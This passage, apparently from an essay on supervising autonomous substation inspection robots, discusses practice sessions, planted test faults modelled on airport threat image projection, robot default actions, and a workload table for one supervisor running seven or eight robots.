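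The supervisor in the earlier example took over the robot only twice a year. Driving it for ten minutes every other night would give them 100 sessions in a 200-night year. Inspection can continue during these sessions, because the supervisor can steer the robot to the next few points and take the pictures. The round will take longer. An unpractised driver may also damage the robot, so the first sessions are best held in an open part of the yard.

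Supervisors can use a simulator to rehearse problems that ordinary driving does not prepare them for, such as a lost link to the robot or a map that is off by three metres. Remote-handling teams at the Joint European Torus similarly rehearsed equipment failures in a mock-up. Some rehearsals should begin without an alarm, so that supervisors also practise discovering the problem. The failures should vary, because repeating the same three every month would mostly teach supervisors to recognise the exercise.

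### Planting faults among the images

Airports use *threat image projection* to keep baggage screeners alert to threats they almost never see. The system inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals the test. The planted images make targets less rare, which matters because people who hardly ever find anything become more inclined to decide that nothing is there. They also give screeners feedback and let the airport measure the detection rate.

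Inspection has the same difficulty, since a supervisor may see a real fault only once every three weeks. Two planted faults a night would give them 400 tests a year. A supervisor who found 360 of them would have a detection rate of 90%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. After only 20 nights, the margin would be about nine points, which is too wide to judge one person's performance.

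Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, point out that some planted threats look artificial, which may undermine the method. At the substation, a hot spot pasted into a thermal image might have edges that are too sharp, and supervisors could learn to spot the editing instead of the fault. Real pictures of faulty joints from the same camera would be more convincing, though a new site may have very few.

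If the software tests supervisors by planting faults in images, it must reveal each test as soon as the supervisor has answered, before anyone sends out a technician. It must also keep the original image, in case the planted fault covers a real one. Supervisors should know that tests occur and what happens to the results. They may mistake a real fault for a test and feel no urgency, which is dangerous, so the procedure should require the same response to both.

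### Needing less attention

All these remedies are meant to make people more attentive. An operating organisation can instead work out what would happen if the supervisor noticed nothing for ten minutes, and redesign the mission until that outcome is acceptable.

The Army research that Barnes and colleagues review supports leaving urgent stops to the machine. In a scale model of an Iraqi city, people manually controlling a robot vehicle detected possible hazards and stopped with 37% accuracy. When software did the detecting and stopping, accuracy was 67%, or 58% if a person then had to identify the object. The software still failed to stop a third of the time, which is dangerous, but relying on the person would have been worse.

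A second experiment in the same programme compared ways of sharing decisions about pedestrians. In one arrangement, the robot stopped and waited for a person to approve its next action. In another, it went ahead unless the person overrode it, and this produced the best decisions overall. People who had to approve every action tended to second-guess reliable software, although they trusted that arrangement more than full autonomy.

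The participants were expecting pedestrians, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a supervisor would perform in the fifth hour of a quiet night. A supervisor who looks away can't use the right to override, and the robot's default action then decides the outcome. For the substation robot, the default should usually be to stop, stand clear and ask for instructions. This would interrupt the supervisor more often, as with the forklift, whose collision software caused most of the calls for help.

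This approach protects technicians and robots better than it protects the transformer. A robot can stop for a person without a supervisor's help, but it cannot make somebody recognise a loose joint. Stored images can be checked again the next morning, but that may be too late for an overheating joint. A supervisor with even less to do during the round may also be more bored.

### A night at the substation

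The first change to the night shift should be to the robots. Each robot should stop for people by itself, have a safe state for every arrangement in which it works, and trigger a control room alarm if its regular signal disappears. A supervisor can then go for coffee with a portable alarm and a tablet, and a stuck robot will wait.

The screen shows each robot's plan, the reason for any change, and its expected finishing time and battery charge. Each request for help has four parts and a picture, and the software ranks requests by the latest time the supervisor can start on them. Urgent alerts go straight to the supervisor, while the others wait for 20-minute checking sessions. Between sessions, the supervisor reviews the map and the lists of completed points. Two planted faults appear each night, and the supervisor has ten minutes of practice that alternates between driving a robot and handling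 a simulated failure.

These measures take time. Each robot already needs 40 minutes a night, ten for its call and 30 for its alerts. The table includes five minutes for each planted fault and three 15-minute breaks in the eight-hour shift.

| | Seven robots | Eight robots |
|---|---|---|
| Calls and alerts | 280 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Planted faults | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Practice | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
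| Total work | 300 minutes | 340 minutes |
| Time available after breaks | 435 minutes | 435 minutes |
| Share of time busy | 69% | 78% |

Without breaks, tests or practice, a supervisor could handle eight robots and stay under the 70% workload limit. With them, the maximum is seven, because an eighth robot would raise the workload to about the level that MOSAIC's developers wanted to reduce. If the side-by-side pictures cut each alert check from five minutes to two, a supervisor of seven robots would save about two hours a night. The operating organisation could use that time to add robots or to have the supervisor check joints just below the temperature limit, where a fault raises no alert.
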